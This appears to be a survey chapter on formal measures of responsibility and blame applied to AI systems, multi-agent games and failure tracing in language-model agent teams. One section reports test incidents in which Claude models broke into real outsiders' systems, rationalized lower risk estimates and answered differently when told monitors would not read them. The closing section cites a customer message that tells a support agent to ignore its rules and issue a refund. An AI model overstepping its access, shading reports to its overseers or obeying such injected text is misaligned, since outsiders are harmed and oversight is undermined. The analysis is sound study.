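When the members differ, the division is less obvious. In another example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees is good. One member votes no and believes that each of the other six has a 60% chance of voting yes, which gives the bill a 54% chance of passing. If all seven members put pressure on each other, at a cost of 100 each, each of the other six would vote yes with probability 95%, and the bill would almost certainly pass. This would raise the probability of passing by 0.45, and adjusting for the cost gives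 a group blameworthiness of 0.39.

This member's share is 0.073 if changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000, and 0.120 if it would have cost her only 500. If pressure is less effective, the group's blameworthiness falls to 0.317, but hers rises slightly to 0.079, because her own vote matters more when the group has few other ways to pass the bill. Even if she had voted yes, her share would have been 0.022, because she could still have pressured the others.

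Some philosophers doubt that we can always divide a group's blame in this way. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper, who compares a group to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so no single ingredient accounts for a definite part of the flavour.

### Three conditions for moral responsibility

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, asks when an agent is responsible for an outcome at all, and proposes three conditions:

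- **Control:** The agent had control over its action. Beckers assumes that an AI system meets this condition whenever its program is running correctly.
- **Causation:** The action caused the outcome.
- **Knowledge:** The agent believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. This is true if some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. It is also true if an alternative would have left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the agent's own action caused it.

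The last part of the knowledge condition is the main departure from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. It makes both snipers responsible, because each could have avoided causing the death without making it more likely.

Avoiding the outcome takes priority over avoiding being its cause. In one of Beckers's examples, a bomb has two switches. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that someone else will turn on the first switch, which would set off the bomb by itself. He turns on the second, which guarantees an explosion. Because of the way the bomb is wired, he would cause the explosion with probability 0.4 by turning his switch on and 0.6 by leaving it off. He would therefore be excused under an earlier definition by Braham and van Hees, which considers only the probability of causing the outcome. He is not excused under Beckers's definition, because he raised the probability of an explosion from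 0.6 to 1.

Beckers also rejects the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of causation, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use. Suppose Ann loads Ben's gun, but Ben doesn't shoot. Carl, who shoots only if Ben doesn't, kills a prisoner. Under the modified definition, Ann's loading the gun and Ben's decision not to shoot are jointly a cause of the death. Beckers instead requires a cause to be a necessary part of a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome, or to lead to the outcome through a chain of such links. The agent's alternative must also not lead to the outcome by the same route. Under this definition, loading the gun is not part of the cause, because nobody fired it.

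To measure the degree of responsibility, Beckers compares the action a with the best alternative a″. This is the alternative that makes the outcome least likely and, if several do so equally, the one least likely to cause it. The degree is

d = [Pr(o | a) − Pr(o | a″)] + α × max(0, Pr(a causes o) − Pr(a″ causes o)),

where α sets the importance of causing the outcome. The two snipers each have a degree of α, because their shots made no difference to the probability of death but were certain to cause it.

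The formula fits the results of some experiments on people. Suppose one sniper fires 90% of the time and the other 10%, and each knows this about the other. If one bullet is enough to kill the victim, the first bracket is 0.9 for the reliable sniper and 0.1 for the hesitant one. If the victim dies only when both fire, these numbers swap. In the experiments Beckers cites, people likewise assigned more responsibility to the agent who acted typically when one action was enough, and to the agent who acted unusually when both were needed.

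But the definition has an abrupt cut-off. Suppose a member of a firing squad is sure that a slightly more accurate shooter will take his place if he refuses to fire. Refusing would make the prisoner's death slightly more likely, so he does not meet the knowledge condition and has no responsibility. If the replacement were exactly as accurate, his degree of responsibility could be as high as α.

### Models that took real systems for a simulation

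In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its language models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' computer systems. The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models had to break into a fictional target. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environments, built by an outside partner, connected to the real internet.

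In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When researchers later replayed part of the run and asked how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5%. The table compares this answer with 60%, an invented figure for the probability the evidence warranted, and measures the cost of stopping on a scale with N = 10. It assumes that the model's actions were certain to cause harm if the target was real, and that stopping would have prevented that harm.

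| Cost of stopping | Blameworthiness if the probability is 0.05 | Blameworthiness if the probability is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

The choice of probability makes a twelvefold difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave this choice open, while *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes judging AI systems by the beliefs a responsible system should have.

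Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the system outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized signs of the real internet after 1% of its actions. A good simulation would also produce many realistic outputs, so the 79% is not the probability that the systems were real. But the gap between 79% and 1% suggests that the model was capable of a better estimate than 5%.

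The bottom row of the table shows a problem with the cost discount. If we measure cost by the agent's own values, stopping will always be very costly for a model that places little value on anything except finishing its task, so the model will get very little blame. Friedenberg and Halpern also allow costs to be measured by society's view, which seems better here.

The measure also leaves out how bad the outcome is. A 5% chance of a scratched car and a 5% chance of a death both give 0.05. Suppose the harm to outsiders would be 100 and the loss from stopping would be 2, on the same scale. At 5%, the expected harm is 5, so the model should have stopped even by its own estimate. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite a 5% chance of harm, it lowered its estimate to 1–2%. The expected harm would then be between 1 and 2, no more than the loss from stopping. If we accepted the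 new estimate, we would excuse the model because of what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing.

The result also depends on the outcome we ask about. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 47% that it belonged to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organizers, and 25% that it belonged to a real company unrelated to the exercise. Based on these estimates, the model's blameworthiness before any discount for cost would be about 0.72 for entering a real company's system and 0.25 for entering one without permission.

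### The share of those who set up the test

Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Both the configuration error and the model's actions were therefore but-for causes.

We can divide the blame between the model and the testers using Friedenberg and Halpern's method. Suppose again that the probability of harm was 0.6, that stopping had a cost of 2 for the model, and that checking the environment had a cost of 1 for the testers. The model alone has a group blameworthiness of 0.48, and the testers alone have 0.54. Together they also have 0.54, because the check alone would have prevented the harm. The model's share is ½ × (0.48 + 0) = 0.24, and the testers' share is ½ × (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.30.

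This calculation may be unfair to the testers, because the evidence behind the figure of 0.6 appeared only after the test began. Suppose that, before the test, the model would attack whatever it reached, but an unchecked environment had only a 2% chance of being open to the internet. The testers' share is then 0.01. But if they set up 50 unchecked environments, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, so they are much more blameworthy for never checking than for failing to check once.

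The testers could also have taken the simple precaution of making it easier for the models to stop. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented it. It tried to stop seven more times. In another incident, a research model lost access to its target and then broke into an unrelated system. Researchers replayed this run with an instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, it ended the task within four turns of losing its target. A missing exit reduces a model's blameworthiness if it makes stopping harder.

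When training the final version of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some exercises designed to teach models appropriate limits, which it now considers a mistake. At the time, it had little evidence that the exercises helped, and its tests showed only a small difference without them. How blameworthy the decision was depends on whether we judge Anthropic by what it knew or by what further tests could have shown.

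### Can a learned policy have beliefs?

All these calculations require the agent to have an epistemic state, and a learned policy may not have one. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) argues that an AI system can cause harm but cannot meet the other conditions for blame, because it is not a moral agent and does not understand its actions. On this view, a language model's answer of "5%" is text that does not express a degree of belief.

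The incidents give some support to this objection. In its first report, in July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements. Claude Mythos 5's answers depended heavily on when and how the researchers asked. When they asked soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of answers, but the rate fell almost to zero when they asked later. In another test, the rate rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers told it that nobody monitoring the run would read the answer.

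One reply is to infer beliefs from behaviour instead. If changing the evidence for a claim changes what the model does, we have some reason to say it had a belief about that claim. By this test, Claude Opus 4.7 believed it had permission. Evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it interacted with the company's system, but a notice forbidding access reduced the rate from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero.

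Claude Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. When it was about to commit to its plan, it mentioned that its surroundings might be real in about 11% of replays, and in 88% when the evidence for this was stronger, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays in both cases. When told outright in a message that the system was on the public internet, it always gave up its original route, though in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

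We cannot distinguish an agent's beliefs from its values by its behaviour alone. Suppose stopping would lower an agent's utility by 2, and it goes ahead. It might think there is a 1% chance of a harm that it rates at 100, or a 60% chance of a harm that it rates at 3. In the first case it may be mistaken about the risk, but in the second it is reckless, because it thinks harm is likely and gives it little weight.

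Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic did this with a tool that translates the activity into sentences. In 19% of the actions where Claude Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. But such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

The other reply is to ask what a reasonably careful system would have concluded from the same information, as with the doctor who did not know about a drug's side effects. Qi and colleagues apply such a standard to systems in which an AI passes cases to a human when it is unsure. If the AI decides a case wrongly by itself, they hold both the AI and the designers of the referral mechanism responsible, even if the human would have made the same mistake, because a responsible AI should always consider that a human might help.

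Judging the model by a standard of reasonable care avoids the question of whether it has beliefs, but someone has to decide what reasonable care requires. For the incidents, one possible standard is what copies of the same model concluded when they saw the evidence without the rest of the run. That would at least not require more than the model was capable of.

### How people judge humans and AI systems

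People are willing to attribute foresight to AI systems. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 68 on average and the user's at 38. They rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

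A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | Foresight of the AI | Foresight of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and told the AI to hack | 47 | 87 | 52 | 81 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 | 69 | 42 |
| AI chose the goal and chose to hack | 73 | 49 | 69 | 41 |

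When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the theft would have been about as unlikely without the AI as without the user, yet they blamed the user far more. A measure based only on how much each agent raised the probability of harm cannot easily explain this. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows orders as having little autonomy. If so, people treat control as a matter of degree, whereas Beckers assumes that a working AI system always has control. The incidents fall between the first two rows, since the testers told the models to hack, but not to hack real companies.

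When the roles were reversed, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human carried them out, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even for the same action. Adding the AI's developer to the story reduced the causal role that participants gave the user, but not the role they gave the AI. People therefore don't seem to divide a fixed total, as the Shapley value does, although the experiment used separate scales and so didn't require them to.

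People also consider what actually happened when they judge responsibility. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, simulated cases in which a human and an AI share control of a car. They predicted that judgments of responsibility would depend on how unexpected each agent's action was and on what would have happened otherwise. Both factors affected participants' judgments, but so did how much each agent had contributed to the outcome, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure leaves out.

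*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compared a mathematical measure of human responsibility with how much participants contributed and how responsible they felt. The measure correlated strongly with both. It implies that people working with a much more capable system have little causal responsibility, even if they officially have a major role.

People's judgments of AI responsibility differ between settings. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, studied how 321 people judged decisions shared between a human and an AI. According to Carro and Lagnado, participants tended to hold the AI more responsible. But in the other research Carro and Lagnado review, people judged humans and AI systems about equally in healthcare, and blamed a robot less than a human for the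 same decision in farming. People may also hold an AI responsible without seeing it as an agent. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study of drivers with AI assistants, in which participants gave the assistants part of the responsibility even when they regarded them as mere tools.

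## Responsibility as the power to prevent an outcome

Most of the definitions so far start from what an agent's act caused or how much it raised the probability of harm. A second tradition starts from what the agent could have done instead. Its guiding principle is that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt, who devised the puzzle about Jones and Black, formulated this principle to attack it. Researchers in this tradition take "could have done otherwise" to mean that the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome.

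### From a causal model to a game

The usual model for such questions is a concurrent game structure, which consists of:

- a set of agents and a set of states
- the moves available to each agent in each state
- a rule that gives the next state for every combination of moves
- a list of the facts that are true in each state

All the agents move at once. An agent may have only one available move, which amounts to doing nothing. A strategy specifies an agent's move after every possible sequence of states.

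Kerkhove and colleagues show how to build such a structure from a causal model in a given context. Suppose the semi-autonomous car hits an obstacle because the driver is distracted and the detector fails to signal. The steps are:

1. Divide the endogenous variables into agent variables (the driver, the detector and the assistant) and environment variables (such as the collision).
2. Put the agents in order, so that each one moves after the agents that influence it. The driver and the detector move first, at the same time, and the assistant moves second.
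3. Create a starting state, where every variable has the value it has in the original model.
4. Let each agent choose any value of its variable when its turn comes. Every combination of choices leads to a new state, so the structure is a tree. The car has one starting state, four states after the first moves and eight final states.
5. Treat all the choices made so far as interventions, and solve the equations to find out what is true in each new state.

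The car crashes in two of the eight final states, those where the driver and the assistant both drive on. The number of states is at most proportional to the size of a full table of the model's equations, but that table at least doubles in size with each added variable.

In the *causal strategy profile*, every agent does what its equation prescribes, given the earlier moves. Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group's choices are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have prevented it while all the other agents followed this profile. The two traditions therefore agree about but-for causes.

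The proof does not show that the group is minimal. The driver and the assistant could have prevented the crash together, but each could also have prevented it alone, so the pair is not a cause. The theorem needs the extra condition that no smaller part of the group could have prevented the outcome.

The power to prevent an outcome is also less useful for identifying other actual causes. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's water, and an accomplice would have done so if the assassin had not. The assassin alone had no strategy to save the victim, because an accomplice who follows the model would have poisoned the water instead. We get the right result if we hold the accomplice's restraint fixed when we build the game, but to do that we must already know the witness. In the original game, the assassin and the accomplice could have saved the victim together, but this does not show which of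 them caused the death.

### What the others would have done

The condition about the other agents matters for the detector, whose signal would have prevented the crash only because the assistant's policy is to brake when it gets one. Many definitions of strategic responsibility are stricter and require a strategy that prevents the outcome whatever the other agents do.

| Agent | What it could have done | Prevents the crash if the others follow the model | Prevents the crash whatever the others do |
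|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Brake | Yes | Yes |
| Detector | Signal | Yes | No, the assistant might ignore the signal |
| Assistant | Brake | Yes | Yes |

The stricter requirement has an advantage when policies are learned. An investigator who does not know whether the assistant ignores signals cannot tell whether the detector's failure was a but-for cause of the crash, but can still tell that the detector had no guaranteed way to prevent it. The disadvantage is that often nobody meets the requirement.

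### When agents cannot tell which context they are in

Each game represents one context, so an uncertain context requires a separate game for each possibility. Kerkhove and colleagues suggest that a version with knowledge could solve this problem, but leave it for future work.

Such a version would need a relation that links the states an agent cannot tell apart, and a restriction on strategies, since agents cannot respond to differences they do not notice. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) describes the standard approach, in which an agent must make the same move in all the states it cannot distinguish, and a group's strategy must work from every state that at least one member considers possible.

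Suppose a box has fallen into one of two lanes, and a driving assistant knows this but cannot see which lane. It stays in the left lane and hits the box. In the game for the actual context, it could have avoided the crash by moving right, so staying left was a but-for cause. But if the box had been on the right, moving right would have caused a crash. No choice of lane works in both contexts, so the assistant had no strategy it could have relied on to avoid a crash. If it could also have braked, which works in both contexts, it would have had such a strategy.

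In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) criticize an earlier definition for testing the alternative strategy only from the actual state, which they consider appropriate for causation but not for strategic responsibility. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes how they separate the two notions. Their causal version matches but-for causes when they translate a causal model into a game tree, while their strategic version accounts for what the agents could distinguish.

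The standard restriction can also be too strict. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, give an example of an agent who knows that one of her choices will leave her briefly unsure which of two states she is in. She also knows that whatever she does then, she will reach a state where she knows how to get the result she wants. Under the standard restriction, she has no strategy, because no single move would work in both states. Naumov and Tao think she is responsible if she fails, because she knew in advance that she could succeed.

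For groups, we must also decide who has to know that the strategy would work. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) requires every member to know this. They consider it too weak to require only that the members could deduce it by pooling their knowledge, and too strong to require that everyone also knows that everyone knows, and so on.

### Nobody responsible, or several agents

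A *responsibility gap* occurs when something bad happens and no single agent had a strategy to prevent it. *Diffusion of responsibility* occurs when more than one agent had such a strategy. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider both undesirable. They object to diffusion because each agent can blame the others or leave it to them to act.

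In one example, two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only if both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. In another example, a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the state governor both support clemency. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible, because neither could have guaranteed clemency alone.

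The gap in the clemency case comes from the definition. As a group, the board and the governor had a strategy to prevent the execution, and their refusals are a joint cause of it, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2 each. Both are also responsible under a different notion, "seeing to it", which applies to agents whose acts made the outcome certain.

Changing the order in which agents act can remove a responsibility gap in some cases, although no order removes it in the clemency case. Suppose Ann, Bob and Charles form a dance team, and each has a red, a white and a blue costume. The team must send a woman and a man in the same colour to an opening ceremony, or the judges will disqualify it. If all three choose independently and pick different colours, nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses first and the others see her choice, Bob and Charles could each have matched it, so both are responsible.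 If Ann chooses last, only she is responsible, because she can always match one of the men but neither of them can guarantee a match.

Naumov and Tao ask when a procedure for making yes-or-no decisions has no responsibility gaps for either answer. If everyone can see all the earlier moves, this is true exactly when the procedure is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that however the decision unfolds, at some point one agent can guarantee either answer. For instance, suppose a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which decides by majority vote. No committee member can determine the vote alone, but the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides because the dean could have chosen either answer.

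Safeguards often give each of several people the power to prevent an outcome. To launch American Minuteman missiles, the President must give an order and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If an enemy attacks and the missiles stay in their silos, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch alone.

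Checking a large procedure for these problems is hard, even if each agent acts only once, in a fixed order. Jiang and Naumov represent the procedure by a logical formula, because a full table of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of agents. Checking that there is no diffusion is as hard as any question of the form "for every x, is there a y such that a given formula holds?" (the class Π₂). Checking that there are no gaps is as hard as any question of the form "for every x, is there a y such that, for every z, a given formula holds?" (Π₃). Surprisingly, checking that there is neither is only as hard as checking that there is no diffusion.

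### Causing an outcome without being able to prevent it

Someone can contribute to a harm without having had the power to prevent it, and the reverse is also possible. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) uses one model to define causal responsibility, which is based on contribution, strategic responsibility, which is based on the power to prevent the harm, and a combined kind that requires both.

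The method for finding causes first identifies the joint move that brought about the outcome, then earlier joint moves that made it possible. It then removes every individual move that was not needed, and it never counts an agent that does nothing as a cause. If Suzy and Billy's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it, the method gives two separate causal chains, one for each child.

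In the main example, two killers each add half of a lethal dose to a drink. A waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have. An agent or group has strategic responsibility for the attempted murder if it could have prevented the attempt while the others kept their strategies.

| | Causal responsibility | Strategic responsibility | Combined |
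|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No | No |
| The guard | No | Yes | No |

The combined notion identifies the killers, but it also excuses a guard whose job was to intervene, because of the rule that doing nothing is never a cause. Yet the guard's inaction was a but-for cause of the attempted murder, and on Kerkhove and colleagues' approach the causal and strategic verdicts on the guard would agree. In the car example, the rule also implies that an assistant that fails to brake is never a cause of a crash, if driving on counts as doing nothing.

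The combined notion does not require groups to be minimal either. The killers and the waiter all contributed to the same causal chain and could together have prevented the attempt, so the group of three has combined responsibility. If we considered only minimal groups, each killer would be responsible individually, since half a dose was not enough.

Karimian and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out knowledge, intentions and obligations. A waiter who knew about the poison would therefore get the same result as one who did not. They suggest that including obligations could help distinguish people with a duty to act from other bystanders.

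### Chance and the icy junction

Chance makes guarantees even rarer, but the games that Kerkhove and colleagues build do not include it. Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, suggests using Markov games, in which moves lead to new states with given probabilities. This would also require dividing continuous variables into a finite number of ranges. Agents that influence each other also pose a problem, because building the game requires knowing who moves first.

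Mu and Najib start from games with chance rather than causal models. Each agent has a policy that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it belongs to a group whose policies together guarantee the outcome, but the other members' policies alone do not. Under this definition, both vehicles are responsible at the snowy junction mentioned earlier, where neither brakes. If each braked half the time, no group's policies would guarantee a crash, and neither vehicle would be responsible.

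They therefore also define a degree of responsibility. For each group A, they keep the policies of its members fixed and assume that all other agents do whatever makes the outcome least likely. The probability of the outcome is then v(A), and an agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value in the game defined by v. When the vehicles brake, the first fails to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. They crash only if neither stops.

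| Vehicles whose policies stay fixed | v(A) if neither ever brakes | v(A) if each brakes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.48 |
| Only the first | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Only the second | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| **First vehicle's degree** | **0.64** | **0.28** |
| **Second vehicle's degree** | **0.24** | **0.08** |

If neither ever brakes, the first vehicle's degree of responsibility is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. If both brake and still crash, neither has any responsibility.

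These degrees of responsibility describe the vehicles' policies, not what happened on one occasion. Suppose each vehicle brakes half the time. In one crash, the first brakes and skids while the second drives straight on. The first vehicle's degree is still 0.28 and the second's is still 0.08, although only the first tried to stop.

The final degrees of responsibility don't depend on the assumption that everyone outside a group would have tried to prevent the harm, which seems unrealistic. We always get the same Shapley values if we instead divide the harm according to how much each group could have prevented while everyone outside it kept their actual policies. That amount is v for all the agents minus v for those outside the group, so an agent's contribution when agents are added in one order equals its contribution to v in the reverse order.

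Both calculations still assume that agents who change their behaviour as a group cooperate perfectly. In the clemency case, the board and the governor each get a degree of 1/2, even if the governor would certainly have refused whatever the board did. The two factories also get 1/2 each, although either could have saved the fish alone. The degrees therefore do not distinguish a responsibility gap from diffusion. To know what one agent could have achieved, an investigator must still find out what the others would have done.

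### Responsibility for risks

Most definitions of strategic responsibility apply only if the harm occurred. Gladyshev and colleagues argue that agents can also be responsible for creating an unnecessary risk, whether or not harm occurs. The law punishes some behaviour of this kind, such as reckless driving or leaving a gun where a child can reach it.

In one example, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment. A medical advisor can choose treatment A, B or C, which reduce the risk to 55%, 30% and 10% respectively. No treatment is certain to save the patient, so under the usual definition the advisor is not responsible for a death even after choosing A. In another example, a self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident if it keeps its speed. Speeding up raises the risk to 0.005%, and stopping at a parking lot removes it. Under the usual definition, a car that keeps its speed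 and has an accident is responsible, because it could have stopped.

Gladyshev and colleagues consider three alternatives. An agent could be responsible for exceeding a fixed risk limit when it could have stayed within it, for not choosing the safest option, or for increasing the existing risk. The table applies them with a limit of 20% for the patient and 0.001% for the car.

| Choice | Risk | Exceeds the limit | Not the safest option | Increases the risk |
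|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treatment B | 30% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treatment C | 10% | No | No | No |
| Speed up | 0.005% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the same speed | 0.001% | No | Yes | No |
| Stop | 0% | No | No | No |

They do not claim that any one of these is right for every case. Requiring the safest option makes sense for the patient, but it would mean cars should never leave the parking lot. Forbidding only increases in risk suits the car better, but it excuses the advisor who chooses A, and it would also excuse a car that is already speeding and keeps going.

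All three give yes-or-no answers, so they treat A and B alike. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness, which also does not require the harm to happen, gives 0.45 for A and 0.2 for B, before any discount for what would be lost by preventing the harm, such as by stopping the car. Gladyshev and colleagues' definitions identify the smallest groups that knew how to keep the risk down whatever the others did.

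Who is responsible can depend heavily on the limit. At the snowy junction, the first vehicle could have guaranteed a crash risk of at most 20% by braking, the second at most 60%, and the two together at most 12%. Suppose neither brakes and both know these figures. If the limit on crash risk is 70%, each vehicle is responsible individually. At 30%, only the first is. At 15%, they are responsible only as a pair, and at 10%, nobody is.

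## Tracing failures in teams of language-model agents

An investigator can often find out what the other language-model agents in a team would have done by running them again. Nobody can write down a large language model's policy, but anyone with access to the model can give it the same input repeatedly and see what it does. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) treats the work of Triantafyllou and colleagues as a theoretical basis for studying failures in these teams. In practice, many researchers still have a person or another model read the log and identify what went wrong.

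### A run as a causal model

In a typical team, an orchestrator divides a task and sends messages to agents that search the web, read files or write code. One agent acts at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run of such a team as a structural causal model whose parts match those of the earlier models.

| Part of the causal model | In a team of language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Information state | The agent's instructions, its list of tools and the messages it has received |
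| Policy | The language model and its sampling settings, which give a probability for every possible reply |
| Context | The random numbers used in sampling, and whatever determines how the tools respond |
| Trajectory | The log of messages, tool calls and results |

(Engineers often call the text a model receives its "context", but in a causal model this text is the information state.)

### What can be replayed

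We can restore an agent's information state by giving it the recorded messages again, but restoring its environment is harder. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, re-executed the recorded commands of coding agents and compared every result with the log. The results matched for only 70 of 94 runs, because the others printed values that change between executions.

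Restoring a saved state exactly may not be enough to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state and continued with a fixed program in place of a language model. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and at 20%, 20 did. The snapshots were identical but left out the random number generator's position. When the researchers restored this too, all 24 continuations matched. In causal terms, they had at first restored the state but not the context. The differences never changed the final result in this test, so checking only the final results would have missed them.

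The language model adds randomness of its own. Shah reports that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed produces the same output every time. A model on a provider's servers may not, even at temperature 0 (the setting meant to remove randomness), because rounding varies slightly with how many requests the server handles together. Some tool calls should not be repeated. For example, re-running a refund would pay the customer twice.

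We also can't use exact replay to find out what would have happened after a change. Once one message is different, later agents get new inputs, and what we conclude about how they would have replied depends on which equations we assume, such as those of a Gumbel-max model. Researchers therefore usually run the altered version with fresh randomness, ideally many times, and compare success rates.

### Naming the agent and the step

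In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set the task of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure from the log of the failed run. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. We keep everything before t, replace the mistake with a correct action and correct the later actions to match. If the team then succeeds, the pair (i, t) is a *decisive error*. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

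This but-for test compares the actual run with one in which every agent does well from step t onwards, regardless of their real policies. Read literally, it always selects the first mistake, as long as the task is possible.

The Who&When dataset has 184 logs from 127 systems that failed to answer questions requiring web research or reasoning. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, each for one question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps.

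Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. Often several agents in the same log had made mistakes, so the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious, and that isn't always the earliest one.

The first automated attempts used the language model GPT-4o. Showing it the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with an accuracy of about 54%. Showing it one step at a time worked best for naming the step. Given the correct answer to the question as well, it named the right step only 25.5% of the time on the algorithm-generated systems and 7.0% on the hand-crafted one, compared with 19.1% and 4.2% for random guessing. On the longest logs, accuracy was close to zero.

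### Correcting a step and running the rest

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, label failures by running the team again instead of asking experts. For each failed run:

1. A language model gets the full log, any error messages and the correct solution.
2. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction that does not give away the solution.
3. The run continues from the corrected step.
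4. If the team succeeds, this step is the decisive error and the search ends. If not, the search moves on to the next step.

They also take successful runs and corrupt one step. If the team then fails, they use the corrupted step as the label. With both methods, they labelled over 2,000 runs from six multi-agent systems and trained a small language model to predict the labels from the logs alone. On Who&When, the small model identified the right step in 42.9% of the algorithm-generated logs and 20.7% of the hand-crafted ones. The best general-purpose model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, got 40.7% and 17.2%.

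The published procedure reruns the team only once per correction, so luck can affect the labels. Suppose a team makes no mistake in its first five steps and would succeed in 30% of reruns from any of them. The probability that at least one of five reruns succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so the search will usually identify a harmless step as the cause of the failure. In corrupted runs, a harmless change may be labeled as the cause because the team happened to fail after it.

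A control group helps separate a correction's effect from successes that would have happened without it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restores the state before a chosen step and runs the agent five times with a proposed correction and five times with its original action. The difference between the two success rates is the correction's *causal repair*. In the paper's tests, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of reruns from a randomly chosen step even with its original action. Without the control group, a diagnosis would get credit for these successes.

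### Resampling a step under the same policy

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's method, does not need to know the correct action. It has the same agent take the step again:

1. Keep all the steps before step k as recorded.
2. Let the same model choose again at step k, with the same information state.
3. Run the rest of the task and score the outcome.
4. Repeat this many times, and measure how much the probability of a bad outcome changes.

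In one example, a customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. A support agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Suppose the agent would resist the instruction 60% of the time, but always carries out its decisions.

| Step resampled | Probability that the customer gets no refund |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 0.6 |
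| Deciding to give the refund | 0.6 |
| Issuing the refund | 0 |
| Writing the confirmation | 0 |

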